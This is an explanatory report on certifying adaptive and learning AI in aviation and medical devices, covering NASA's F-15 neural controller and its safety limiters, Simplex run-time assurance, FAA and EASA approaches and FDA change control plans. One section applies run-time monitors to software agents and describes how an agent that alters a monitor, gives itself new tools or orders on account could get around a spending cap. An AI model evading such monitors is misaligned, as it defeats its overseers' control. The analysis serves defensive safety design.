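NASA then redesigned the network to use different inputs, learn more slowly during violent manoeuvres and have a smaller dead zone for roll. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the largest roll error in one test manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. With the tail jammed, the average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the first network and 3 with the new one, although they caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

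The learning system improved because engineers studied its failures and rebuilt it. Bomben and colleagues had already had to tune the first version extensively to make it work across its range of speeds and altitudes, and they admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### What let it fly

NASA cleared the aircraft for test flights, a far narrower permission than a civil certificate. The team restricted what a wrong command from the network could do, and did not have to show that the network's commands would always be right.

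The experimental controller operated only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95, and the 2006 handling tests with learning on took place at a single altitude and speed. The cockpit settings allowed about 450 configurations, but the team used a small subset. Engaging the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved each selection. The pilot had three ways to disengage.

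The network also ran on a different computer from the control laws and safety limits, according to Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS*. The network's computer had a single channel, while the other had four redundant channels and a higher software class. If the limits tripped, the aircraft went back to its conventional controller.

Getting those limits right took more than one attempt. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a monitor that disconnected the network when the aircraft left a permitted range of angles, speeds and accelerations. When the engineers tested it against a runaway command to pitch up, the monitor tripped at 6 g, as designed, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

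They therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors how the network's command changes so that it can act before the aircraft responds. It places a window around the command. The command can change at any rate inside the window, which drifts slowly to follow it. A command that reaches the edge can move only at the drift rate, and if it stays there for a fraction of a second, the system disengages. With this limiter, the same runaway peaked at about 2.3 g, and the network could still make large, slow corrections for a damaged tail.

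To check the limiter, the engineers simulated a runaway at every half-second of each manoeuvre, or 40 times in a 20-second manoeuvre. If the predicted load in any run exceeded 80% of the structure's design load, they flew that test only if further analysis cleared it.

These protections guarded against violent commands and excessive loads, but none measured how hard the aircraft was to fly. A pilot could rate the roll handling 7 while every monitored value stayed within its limits.

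Because the damage was simulated, disengaging also gave the pilot back an aircraft with a working tail. In an airliner with real damage, the conventional controller used as the fallback might be unable to cope, a difficulty that Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledged in their plan.

### The Simplex design

Run-time assurance is the general name for this kind of protection. A simple, verified monitor watches a complex component and switches to a safe fallback before the system crosses a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and credit Sha with applying it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

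It works as follows:

1. An untrusted controller runs the system in normal use. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
2. Engineers build a simpler fallback controller and prove that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states.
3. A monitor measures the state of the system at regular intervals and works out every state the system could reach before the next check.
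4. If any of those states lies outside the known set, a switch hands control to the fallback immediately.

In symbols, let S be the set of safe states. Let R, the recoverable region, be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system inside S forever. If Δ is the time between checks, let Reach(x, Δ) be all the states that the system could pass through in that time, starting from x, whatever the untrusted controller commands. The rule is:

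Leave the untrusted controller in charge only if Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the untrusted controller stays in charge, the system will still be in R at the next check, because every state it could reach is in R. If the monitor switches to the fallback, the fallback starts from a state in R and so keeps the system in S. The same reasoning applies at every later check. This proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it still holds if that controller learns or is replaced.

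Finding the recoverable region, R, is usually the hard part. Yang, Islam and colleagues use functions called barrier certificates to prove that a system under the fallback can never cross from R into an unsafe state. In another variant, which needs no verified fallback, the monitor uses simulation to check a specific sequence of backup commands before each step, and keeps the last sequence that passed in case the next one fails.

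### When to brake for a wall

In this example, a vehicle is driving towards a wall at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h). An untrusted controller operates the accelerator and can speed the vehicle up at no more than a = 2 m/s². The fallback slows the vehicle at b = 5 m/s². The monitor checks the distance and speed every Δ = 0.5 seconds, and we assume the brakes act at once.

The vehicle needs a distance of v²/2b to stop from speed v, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. The recoverable region is therefore every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v²/2b. The quantity d − v²/2b also serves as a barrier certificate, because it stays constant during braking. If it starts at zero or above, the vehicle stops before the wall.

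A monitor that waits until the vehicle is 40 metres from the wall will act too late. Suppose the vehicle is 40.1 metres away at one check, so the monitor does nothing. In the worst case, the controller accelerates for the next half-second. The vehicle covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, so it has 29.85 metres left but needs 44.1 metres to stop. It will hit the wall at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

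The monitor must therefore allow for the distance covered before the next check and for the higher speed at the end of it:

switching distance = vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/2b

= 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres

If the vehicle is closer than that at any check, the monitor brakes. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce the distance to 42.8 metres, so the untrusted controller could get closer before the monitor braked. If the brakes needed time to respond, engineers would also have to account for that delay.

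The monitor is reliable only if the numbers it uses are accurate. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 21 m/s that began to brake 44.1 metres from the wall would still hit it at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor's logic had worked correctly. The 6 g trigger on the F-15 had a similar weakness to the 40-metre rule because it acted at the limit and made no allowance for momentum.

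### A practice standard and a fielded system

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a practice standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. In the 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which is written mainly for drones, a "complex function" is any component that has not gone through accepted methods such as DO-178C. The designer surrounds it with a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks data before the other parts rely on it.

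The standard shifts the burden of proof to these surrounding parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet Level A. The designer must also show that, in every condition in which the complex function is meant to operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

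In return, the maker gets more freedom to change the complex function. ASTM says the 2021 revision allows upgrades to that function after the first certification, to minimise later changes to the approval. It is one of the few technical standards that provide for unassured software to keep changing after approval. The examples in its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network for adaptive flight control.

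But authorities do not have to follow a practice standard, and ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* reports that NASA has published its own guidelines, and describes Simplex as an emerging way to bring AI into aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still called for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

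The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, works on the same principle. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, flies the manoeuvre and returns control.

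In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. At 12,500 feet and again at 11,000, his instructor radioed him to recover. At about 9,000 feet, as the instructor shouted a third time, the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot, which ASTM's standard also allows. The system needs data only on where the ground is and how well the aircraft can climb away from it, so it does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, because interrupting deliberate low flying would be hazardous and would lead pilots to switch the system off.

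### Which agent actions can a monitor stop in time?

Run-time assurance requires a monitor that can measure the hazard, a safe fallback, and enough time to reach it. For a software agent, only some actions meet these conditions.

A spending cap meets all three. Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 a day. The hazard is a running total, and the fallback is to refuse further payments, which keeps the total from rising. If every payment has to pass through the monitor, the monitor can approve each one that keeps the day's total within $1,000.

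The delay matters again if the monitor only reads the card statement. Suppose it checks once an hour, the agent can spend up to $200 an hour, and charges take two hours to appear. At any check, the statement could be missing $400 of spending, and the agent could spend another $200 before the next check. The monitor would have to cut the agent off once the statement passed $400, well below the cap.

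The cap would hold even for an agent that rewrites its own prompts or tools, but only if the agent cannot alter the monitor or get around it. The F-15 team prevented alteration by putting the limits on a separate computer. Preventing workarounds is harder with software, because an agent that gives itself a new tool may be able to do things that the monitor's designer never included in Reach(x, Δ). For example, an agent that learns to order on account can run up debts without using the card.

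Dose limits are a partial fit. A monitor can enforce them, as in the hospital example, and UpDoc, a conversational device that the FDA has cleared, relies on fixed insulin dosing rules. But refusing a dose can harm a patient who needs insulin, so the fallback must do more than refuse, for example by calling a nurse who can respond in time.

Engineers can sometimes create the conditions where they don't exist naturally. Deleting a company's files is irreversible, but if the system first makes a protected copy, the files can be restored from it as a fallback. The agent must not be able to access the copy, and somebody has to notice the deletion before the copy expires.

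A misleading message to a customer meets none of these three conditions. No simple measurement shows that a message is misleading, especially if every sentence in it is true. If the customer reads it and cancels an insurance policy, a correction may not restore the cover. The system also does not approach the limit gradually, because a single send command takes it from a harmless state to one it may not recover from.

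Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it would provide time, and discarding the draft would provide a fallback. The monitor would still have to detect misleading messages. A second language model could be used for this, but it would be another complex component that nobody has verified. A company could instead restrict the agent to messages that staff have approved in advance. A simple monitor can check this, but the agent would lose much of the flexibility that made the company want it.

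## How the FAA and EASA treat AI that keeps learning

The network on NASA's F-15 updated its weights 80 times a second, so one hour of flight could produce up to 288,000 slightly different controllers, too many for any authority to certify one by one. The FAA and EASA therefore both separate models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in service. The FAA calls learning in service a research topic, while EASA's first proposed specifications forbid it for now.

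### Learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI" from "learning AI." Engineers train learned AI before it enters service and then freeze its parameters, while learning AI keeps changing during operation. The FAA avoided the more common terms, "offline learning" and "online learning," because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

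Learned AI fits the existing process fairly well. The maker assures the model during design, the FAA accepts that version, and the aircraft's in-service safety programme then covers it. The maker may train a better model on data recorded in flight, but each new version must go through assurance again. The original evidence must cover the conditions the model will meet over the product's life. If those conditions later change, the maker handles the problem under the in-service programme, as it would for a conventional system.

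A learned model can still change quite often. A maker could collect data from every landing by an airline's fleet and retrain the model overnight, and the result would count as learned AI as long as it didn't change in flight. The FAA points out that the time needed for assurance limits how often updates can be released. If assuring an update takes six weeks, the maker can release at most eight or nine versions a year, however quickly it trains them.

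The FAA says "it is not possible to qualify each version" of an AI that keeps learning, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. Either the developer must show that the learning process produces only safe updates, or something around the system must catch the unsafe ones. Honeywell's plan to prove limits on its controller's parameters attempted the first. The FAA is concerned that a system may learn from inaccurate or unrepresentative data and gradually lose the performance that justified its approval. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

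Recurrent certification, which sounds like the periodic checks that pilots take, would show only how the software behaved on the day of the check. The certificate would mean little a month later unless there were also a limit on how much the software could change between checks.

The FAA gives *learning* AI a lower priority than *learned* AI. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, and it expected work on learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. That order makes sense given what manufacturers were asking for, mainly complex algorithms and image processing. But it doesn't address the problem NASA was working on, because retraining a model on the ground can't help a pilot when the aircraft's tail has just jammed.

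### Why a frozen network still breaks traceability

Freezing a network gives the authority a fixed product to examine but doesn't supply the links between requirements and code that DO-178C calls for. In the spoiler software, a reviewer can point to the condition "armed" and find the requirement behind it. A small neural network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,000 weights, and no engineer chose them or wrote a requirement that corresponds to any one of them.

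The FAA explains that a trained network replaces the low-level requirements that a designer would normally derive from higher-level ones. Reviewers can still check that the code multiplies and adds the specified weights correctly, but they can't trace those weights back to the aircraft's requirements.

Reviewers learn as little from code coverage of a network as from code coverage of an agent's main loop. They also cannot find unintended functions by looking for parts that no requirement justifies, because no requirement justifies any individual weight. The FAA warns that a model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable, which makes it harder to list the ways a component might fail.

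The FAA's strategy is to split the problem in two. The program that runs the model is conventional software, and engineers can assure it conventionally. The model is a mathematical function and needs a different kind of evidence. For this the FAA is exploring the Overarching Properties, a framework it developed with NASA and industry:

- *Intent*: the defined behaviour is the behaviour that people actually need.
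- *Correctness*: the product does what its definition says, under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the product beyond that definition does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, though how large depends on the task. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, consults a precalculated table of advice that is hard to fit into certified avionics. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses using neural networks to compress the table. Compression alone loses some information, but a hybrid design called Safety Net can keep the compressed data correct. Engineers can compare the network with the original table, but they have no such table for a camera system that looks for runways, because nobody can list every image it might see.

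### What the FAA planned to publish

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. Whatever technology the equipment uses, they require it to perform its intended function and require the maker to reduce the effects of failure to an acceptable level. In 2024, the FAA lacked guidance on how a maker could show that a trained model meets these requirements. It set out to develop this guidance from experience with individual projects, starting with less critical functions. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on criteria in an issue paper.

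The FAA planned to have drafts of two general policy documents by the end of 2024. One would ask applicants to tell the agency early about any use of AI, and the other would list points for them to discuss with the agency. Position papers on particular uses would follow in early 2026. The FAA's timetable gave no date for advisory circulars, which set out methods the agency accepts from applicants generally.

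The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* was published in June 2026 but describes work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It covers contingency management and run-time assurance, and recommends more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. These recommendations are for the agency, and an applicant can't use them as an accepted route to approval.

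The roadmap also raises the question of why, in run-time assurance, a fallback that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. Usually, the fallback is safe because it does less. For example, a vehicle that brakes whenever it is in doubt avoids collisions but may not reach its destination. The maker therefore has to show that the complex primary system brings enough benefit to justify the added risk of switching between it and the fallback.

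### EASA's levels measure authority

EASA instead started by asking how much a person hands over to the machine. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The sub-levels come from its AI roadmap, as Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, explains them in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | What the AI does | Sub-levels |
|---|---|---|
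| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | – |
| 1 | Assists a person, who makes the decisions | 1A: general assistance; 1B: help with decision-making |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A: a person can override it; 3B: nobody can |

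According to Mitchell, EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

These levels don't depend on whether the software changes. A frozen controller that flies a drone without supervision would be Level 3, while a program that suggests radio frequencies and learns from each correction would be Level 1. An authority needs the level to judge how much harm the AI could do before a person intervenes, and the FAA's distinction to judge whether the evidence still describes the model in use.

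### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces the broken links with learning assurance. Werner and colleagues describe it as the actions that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required. Much of the scrutiny therefore moves from the code to the data and training.

The central document is the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the AI component must work. EASA uses the term more narrowly than the car industry does. It calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" for the more detailed version that applies to the component containing the model. For a landing aid, the operational domain might include daylight approaches to paved runways, while the operational design domain would specify details such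 as image brightness and the runway's size in pixels.

Conventional aviation development follows a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. A visual landing guidance system is among the use cases in Issue 02 of its concept paper, and for a network that finds runways in camera images, the process would go roughly like this:

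1. Engineers write the requirements, such as how accurately the network must locate the runway, and define the design domain.
2. They collect and label images that represent this domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the network's architecture, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train the model.
5. They test the trained model on images it has never seen, to estimate how well it will generalise. This completes the first V.
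6. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's own processor, perhaps rounding its weights to save memory.
7. They test the converted version on that hardware, because the conversion may have changed its answers.
8. Someone independent checks the work on the data and the learning.
9. The team verifies the finished component against the requirements from step 1, and then integrates it into the larger system.

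Step 2 is harder than it looks because developers can't photograph a runway in every combination of conditions. A design domain with ten parameters, each divided into five bands, has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The developer therefore has to argue that the sample is representative and that the model behaves sensibly between the examples. For this reason, Werner and colleagues want the design domain to include how often different values occur, as well as their ranges. They also note that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them, and that their own framework covers only some of those objectives.

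If the model kept learning in operation, step 4 would restart after the maker had finished step 9. The new data would come from whatever the aircraft encountered, nobody would have checked the labels, and the tests in steps 5 and 7 would apply to an earlier model. Extra monitoring could catch some bad results, but it could not supply the missing evidence about the model in use.

### From concept papers to rules

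EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a product with novel features. On 10 November 2025, as part of formal rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act.

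EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA plans to address reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI later. It told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Makers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. They must also monitor its performance in service.

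EASA says the ban applies "at this stage" and presents it as one of several initial limits, including one on how critical an AI system's function may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans should remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That objection would apply equally to a frozen Level 2 system and to one that keeps learning.

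A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations that EASA lists for amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic control, drone traffic services and aerodromes. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work and does not mention a second, although it does not present the list as complete. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported during the same week that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

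EASA's concept papers have advanced further than the rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, applied only to machine learning. That issue classed large language models as hybrid AI, which EASA left for later. EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and opened it for comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

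Symbolic AI reasons from explicit facts and rules. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. Engineers can do all of this training in a simulator and freeze the model before it flies, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service.

Issue 03 also covers language models. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes Issue 03 as cautiously allowing off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance. For Level 3, the post describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the AI instead of a human. That system resembles the monitor in run-time assurance and would have the same difficulty with hazards that nobody can measure.

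### The industry standard stops at Level C

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the working detail, as they do with DO-178C. For machine learning, a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been writing one since 2019. It will carry two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, sets out the limits of the draft as it stood that August:

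- It covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train the model on examples with known answers.
- The model must not adapt in service.
- It applies up to design assurance Level C, so a maker cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either both correct and qualified or neither. This view does not accommodate a model that keeps learning after deployment, because its correctness can change. A second issue is due to cover reinforcement learning.

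The first issue of the standard is running late. A ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. By that month, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed publication as planned for the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as still under development.

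The standard may not help makers of language-model agents even after it is published. Companies first train language models to predict text, then usually refine them with reinforcement learning. On a plain reading, the first issue would exclude most of these models because of how they were trained, even if all their parameters were frozen.

### Is a frozen agent "learned"?

Suppose an airline wants a cockpit agent that plans diversions. The agent can look up weather, calculate fuel, check runway lengths, message the airline and draft a new flight plan. Its language model, prompts and tools stay fixed, and it keeps no memory between flights.

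The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI in three ways, which classify a runway camera consistently but not the agent. It describes learned AI as "static in the operating environment", which fits the agent. It also describes learned AI as a "fixed and deterministic" algorithm, which fits less well because a language model's answers can vary even when its inputs don't. Finally, it describes learned AI as under the designer's direct control. The agent's designer controls which tools it can use, but not the order in which it uses them.

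By the main definition, the diversion agent is still learned AI because nothing in it adapts from one flight to the next. If the airline let it keep notes and read them on later flights, it would no longer fit that definition, because it would adapt in service through its notes while its parameters stayed frozen. A check that compared only the parameters would not detect this adaptation.

Calling the agent "learned" determines how its maker should handle updates, but doesn't show how anyone could assure the first version. The W-shaped process works best when a model receives an input from a known range and gives one answer. The diversion agent makes a series of choices, and the chance of an error grows with each one. If each choice is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a sequence of ten is entirely right about 90% of the time, and a sequence of fifty about 60%. Real agents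 sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so the true rate may be higher, but testers can't measure it by scoring single answers.

The agent also affects its own inputs. If it checks the weather before the fuel, the fuel calculation may be for a different airport. Engineers therefore can't collect a representative set of inputs in advance without knowing which steps the agent will take, and those steps may change when a prompt is altered. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, so EASA's work on that technique may also be useful for agents.

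The FAA roadmap does not address any of this. It discusses language models only as tools for engineers and reviewers, such as for helping with software tests or looking for gaps in compliance reports. It does assign responsibility to the designer and never to the AI, so the maker of a diversion agent would be responsible for sequences of steps it had never examined.

EASA comes closer, because its levels are based on who makes the decisions and its latest concept paper includes language models and operations without a human present. But its first proposed rules leave generative AI for later. Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 03 nor its September conference paper mentions agents that choose their own sequences of steps.

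An applicant could still propose such an agent to the FAA as an individual project, preferably for a function whose failure would have minor effects. The easiest version to defend would only draft a plan for the pilots to check, and ordinary software would reject any route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had or ended at a runway that was too short. The applicant could then focus the evidence on the software checks and on whether pilots busy with an emergency would notice a bad plan that had passed them.

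## The FDA's predetermined change control plan

An aircraft maker that retrains a frozen model must put each new version through assurance again. American medical device makers faced much the same rule until the FDA began authorising some future versions in advance.

Under the ordinary rule, a maker must generally file a new marketing submission before changing a device's intended use or making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker records lesser changes in its own quality system, the procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Most others go through a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with no predicate.

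The rule also applies to improvements. If a company retrains its software and the share of strokes it detects rises from 85% to 92%, the change probably has a significant effect on effectiveness. Hospitals then keep using the old version until the FDA has reviewed the new one.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA suggested an alternative in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The maker would describe its planned changes and its method for making them safely in the first submission, and the FDA would review both along with the device.

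Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, the maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. Section 515C covers all devices, including those without AI. It also lets the FDA set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

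The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the final text stayed close to the draft. The most noticeable difference was that the final text covered AI in general, not just machine learning.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes the December text as "initial" guidance, but the FDA had already issued it as final. The agency's page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), announces no change of policy and describes the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law-firm summary, describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios,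 which the December text also contains. The guidance is not binding, and makers can still file a submission for each change.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and its intended effect on the device's performance. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, adding compatibility with another brand of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group within the population the device already serves.

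The modification protocol sets out how, for each change, the maker will collect new data, retrain and test the system, deliver the update and tell users about it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and commits to recording any failure and holding back the update. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A table links every planned change to the methods that support it, much as DO-178C requires developers to link code to requirements.

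Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination. A new sensor that reads blood pressure slightly high might be tolerable on its own, and so might a retrained model that sounds its alarm at a slightly lower pressure, but together they could delay the alarm too long.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, it becomes part of the device, and the authorisation letter lists the plan's title and version number. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If the maker and the FDA cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device without one. If a maker departs from its plan, its device may be "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court to seize such devices.

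The FDA does not see the test results for each update before release, so it relies heavily on the maker's quality system. For high-risk devices, it must refuse the plan if the maker's production methods break the quality rules. The quality system provides evidence about process, as in aviation, but the plan also requires every new version to reach a measured level of performance, which the DO-178C objectives do not.

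### An intensive-care alarm, from plan to release

The guidance's appendix describes six hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants fewer false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version catches 90% of real episodes and that the plan allows that rate to fall by at most one percentage point.

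1. The maker submits the device with a plan to retrain the model on more data, and the FDA authorises both.
2. The maker collects new recordings and sets some aside as test data that the developers cannot use.
3. It retrains the model by the method in the protocol.
4. It tests the result. The new model gives significantly fewer false alarms and catches 1,810 of 2,000 real episodes, or 90.5%. The 95% confidence interval reaches down to about 89.2%, just above the floor of 89%, so the model passes.
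5. The maker updates the labelling with the new figures, tells users, installs the new version and files the records in its quality system. It sends the FDA no new submission.

With only 200 episodes in the test set, the same 90.5% would have failed, because the interval would have reached down to about 86.4%. (Both calculations treat the original 90% as exact.)

In a second scenario, the maker retrains the model as planned and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are no worse. The maker would like to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no method for testing it, so the maker has to file a new submission.

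The other five examples divide in a similar way:

| Hypothetical device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | Running on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, but judged against a different reference standard |
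| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that significantly improves detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more compatible X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | A new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

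The ventilator case is the strictest. The maker made a change that the plan listed, but could not judge the results by the standard it had promised. The FDA treats this as a departure from the plan, even if the substitute standard was reasonable.

### Automatic updates and local versions

A maker has to state whether people or software will implement each change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, which it also calls "continuous learning", and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. In the January 2025 webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that learn continuously. His colleague Amir Khan added that it also applies to generative AI, though without specific recommendations. On paper, the FDA is more open to continuous learning than EASA, whose first proposed specifications for aviation rule out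 learning in operation for now.

"Automatic" covers two very different designs. One system might retrain its model every month, run the new version on protected test data and install it only if it passes. The model stays frozen between updates, and each version has its own test result. Another system might adjust its model after every patient. This is much harder to fit into a plan, because the protocol calls for a test before each release and there might be a new version every few minutes. The maker would need to show that every version within the boundaries is safe, which is what Honeywell wanted to prove about its flight controller.

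No authorised device appears to learn continuously while in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were all "locked". A year later, the FDA was still asking basic questions about automatic updates. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on generative AI for mental health, agency official Guerrieri (2025) asked what guardrails a change control plan would need for such updates and how specific the listed changes could be "given the nature of the technology".

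A plan can also let versions differ between hospitals or patients. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should cover changes made for a particular site. One authorisation could therefore cover many models. If 200 hospitals each received four local updates a year, they would have 800 new versions, each needing its own evidence. A single hospital might take years to record the 2,000 episodes in the alarm example, and 200 episodes would not have been enough.

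Section 515C forbids a plan from changing the device's intended use. The FDA also expects changes to stay within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients, because it finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for other conditions or patients. It makes some exceptions, such as changes that allow the device to be used with an additional piece of equipment.

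Nor does a plan cover the new sequences of steps that a step-choosing agent picks, since these are not changes to the device.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, counted 12 plans and 86 newly authorised AI devices in the second quarter of 2026. If all 12 plans belong to those devices, the share was 14%, so plans do not seem to be spreading quickly.

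Change control plans are even rarer among devices already in use. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. Most of those authorisations came before the final guidance. A company must file a new submission to add a plan to an existing device.

Both counts would be more informative if they were broken down by the changes the plans list. As it is, a plan to support two more scanners counts the same as a plan to retrain the model every month.

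One documented case is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The makers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was not unacceptably worse for any of them. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The model was locked before the update and again afterwards, so the update was like an ordinary new release, except that it did not need a new FDA review.

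Plans may be uncommon partly because they require foresight. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European plans to adopt the same mechanism, objects that a maker can include only changes it already anticipates when it applies. Makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. This limit is inherent in the plans. The FDA gives up its later review because it has already reviewed the change, and it can't review a change nobody has thought of.

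### Ten passing updates, ten points lost

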